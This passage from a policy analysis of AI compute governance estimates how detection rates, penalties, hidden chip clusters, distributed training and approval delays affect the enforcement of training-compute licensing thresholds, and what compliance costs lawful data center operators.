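The last row uses Phillips-Robins and colleagues' value for a working data center, about $10 billion per 100 megawatts, so it's probably too high for a site full of older chips.

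No inspection system is likely to reach a 99.9 percent detection rate. Parshall's formula implies that this would take only a little over twice as many inspections as 95 percent, but the formula assumes each visit is an independent chance of detection. If inspectors had the same blind spot at every site, such as a power source they never check, more visits could not raise detection above a certain level. A legislature would do better to raise the penalty than to rely on near-perfect detection.

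Confiscating hardware is a strong threat only to a developer that owns it. A developer that rents would lose only its payments, unless the law adds a large fine or prison. The owner of the rented chips would earn about $192 million from the run but could lose $1.1 billion of hardware, so a detection rate of 15 percent would be enough to deter it. A law that makes owners liable for renting to unlicensed developers could therefore work with much weaker detection than one that punishes only the developer.

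The three levers' combined chance of exposing a run also differs between the two cases. Nobody has measured how likely each lever is to expose a run, but suppose each has a 50 percent chance and they work independently. At a new site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, which is more than enough when the developer has $1 billion of hardware at stake. If the developer rents and only the rental company's records can expose the run, the chance stays at 50 percent, well short of the 84 percent needed.

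The condition also assumes that a developer who is caught gets nothing from the model. That's reasonable if officials stop the run halfway. If they discover it a year later, the developer may already have earned its $1 billion, and evasion is profitable whenever P(caught) is below gain ÷ penalty. If the gain and the penalty are both $1 billion, only certain detection would deter it. Officials would need the legal power to seize the profits as well as the hardware and to forbid any further use of the model, though they could never be sure they had found every copy.

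Parshall points out that evaders act on the risk they perceive. A company convinced that its model will be worth $100 billion would accept odds that look absurd to everyone else. The formula also leaves out individuals. An engineer who would go to prison doesn't weigh that against the company's gain, so criminal liability for staff might deter evasion more than the table suggests.

### Finding hidden chips as the threshold falls

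As training methods improve, a developer can get the same capabilities from less computation, so a government that sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will have to lower it to keep covering dangerous models. Koopmanschap and Barten ask which part of enforcement would fail first if the threshold fell.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: stopping violations at known data centers, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden chips. The first two have a crude fallback. Officials can shut down a data center they know about, and governments could halt chip production at the few factories capable of it. Lowering the threshold makes both tasks more expensive but not impossible. Finding hidden chips has no such fallback, and they argue that it becomes intractable first as the threshold falls, because small clusters don't stand out.

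Smaller facilities are harder to detect from outside, in large part because their cooling equipment is less conspicuous. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and the equipment needed to remove it stands out on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. A facility with 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found at hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that detection starts to fail at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. By the earlier conversion, a developer willing to train for a year could perform about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP on that many chips, which is close to California's threshold.

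The number rests on thin evidence from a single open study, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones that the paper describes. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also warn that a determined evader might hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 32,500 in the example.

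Within the United States, a developer seems unlikely to be able to hide a data center's power use at an industrial site. Parshall counts only about fifty industrial sites that draw enough power to mask even 30 megawatts, most of them in heavily documented industries such as refining and steel. His estimates are generally more hopeful because he assumes inspectors can use utility records and enter buildings at random, so they don't have to recognize a data center from the outside. Enforcing a training limit of 10^26 FLOP would take a few thousand inspections a year, and a limit of 10^25 would take tens of thousands. At 10^24, the strictest limit among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two 16-chip sites would be enough for a run of that size, and Parshall's formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year.

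The two analyses differ in method but point to the same range. A threshold of 10^26 looks enforceable in a country where inspectors can access grid records, 10^25 is doubtful, and 10^24 would require searches on a scale that few governments would tolerate. Sites that generate their own power could make all three thresholds harder to enforce.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that splitting a run across small sites leaves a gap in enforcement, which chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections can narrow. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what a government could do if the gap grew. The government could make smaller clusters register, which would mean more intrusive tracking, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might disguise them.

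Milton Mueller, a critic whom Ansari cites, rejects the whole approach. He calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control over the world's networked machines. That overstates the difficulty at a threshold of 10^26, where a developer still needs thousands of specialized chips from a few suppliers. His argument gets stronger as the threshold falls, and Ansari thinks large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

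Starting the registry early would help more than any single detection method. If every new chip goes to a known address, inspectors have to search only for chips sold before the registry began. Each year, those chips make up a smaller share of the world's supply and are slower relative to new ones.

### The burden on lawful operators

The paperwork would cost licensed companies little. Assuming each of the 5,600 quarterly declarations estimated earlier took $5,000 of staff and legal time, the total would be $28 million a year. A three-month delay at one 100-megawatt site would cost more than six times that.

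In the Carnegie model, opening a site a year late would cost its owner more than paying double for electricity for the life of the site.

| Change at a 100-megawatt American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |

The Enverus forecast implies about 12.5 gigawatts of new American data center capacity a year. If the certificate delayed all of it by three months, the loss under the same model would be about $22 billion for each year's construction. A full year's delay would cost about $68 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe their own results as tentative, and these totals are probably too high because rental prices would rise if every site were late, but even a tenth of the smaller total would far exceed the cost of the forms.

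The agency therefore needs a firm deadline. If it missed the deadline, the site could get power under a provisional certificate and be inspected later. A dishonest developer might get power this way, but the agency would know the address and could still have the power cut off.

Because approvals are slow, governments can also offer faster ones in exchange for cooperation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster review for data centers that meet public conditions, such as using clean power, and note that governments able to shorten approvals have a lot of freedom to set the terms. A training license could be another condition, though they don't propose it. A company that gained three months, worth $178 million, might register its chips and admit inspectors in return. The offer would attract honest companies but do little about a developer who rents instead of building.

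A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs at least $190 million in rent, so the license wouldn't apply to a university lab or a small startup, and a company able to pay that much can afford a compliance officer. The paperwork is therefore a weak basis for the argument, often made by critics of licensing, that it protects the largest firms from competition.

Delay and insurance are more serious. A company with plenty of cash can wait for a certificate, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that delays can make debt-financed projects renegotiate or collapse. Property insurance rules also mostly burden companies with debt. The $200 million premium estimated earlier for $2 billion of catastrophe cover would double the cost of a rented run to $400 million, so a challenger that had raised $300 million for its first large model couldn't afford to train it.

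A rule limited to new connections and new imports would also favor established firms, which could keep using their existing data centers while a newcomer waits for approval. A legislature could reduce this advantage by requiring the same declarations for old sites and by letting a rental company hold the site certificate for all its tenants, so that a new developer would need only the training license. It could also scale the insurance requirement to the size of the run, though a model from a developer with a small budget might do just as much harm.
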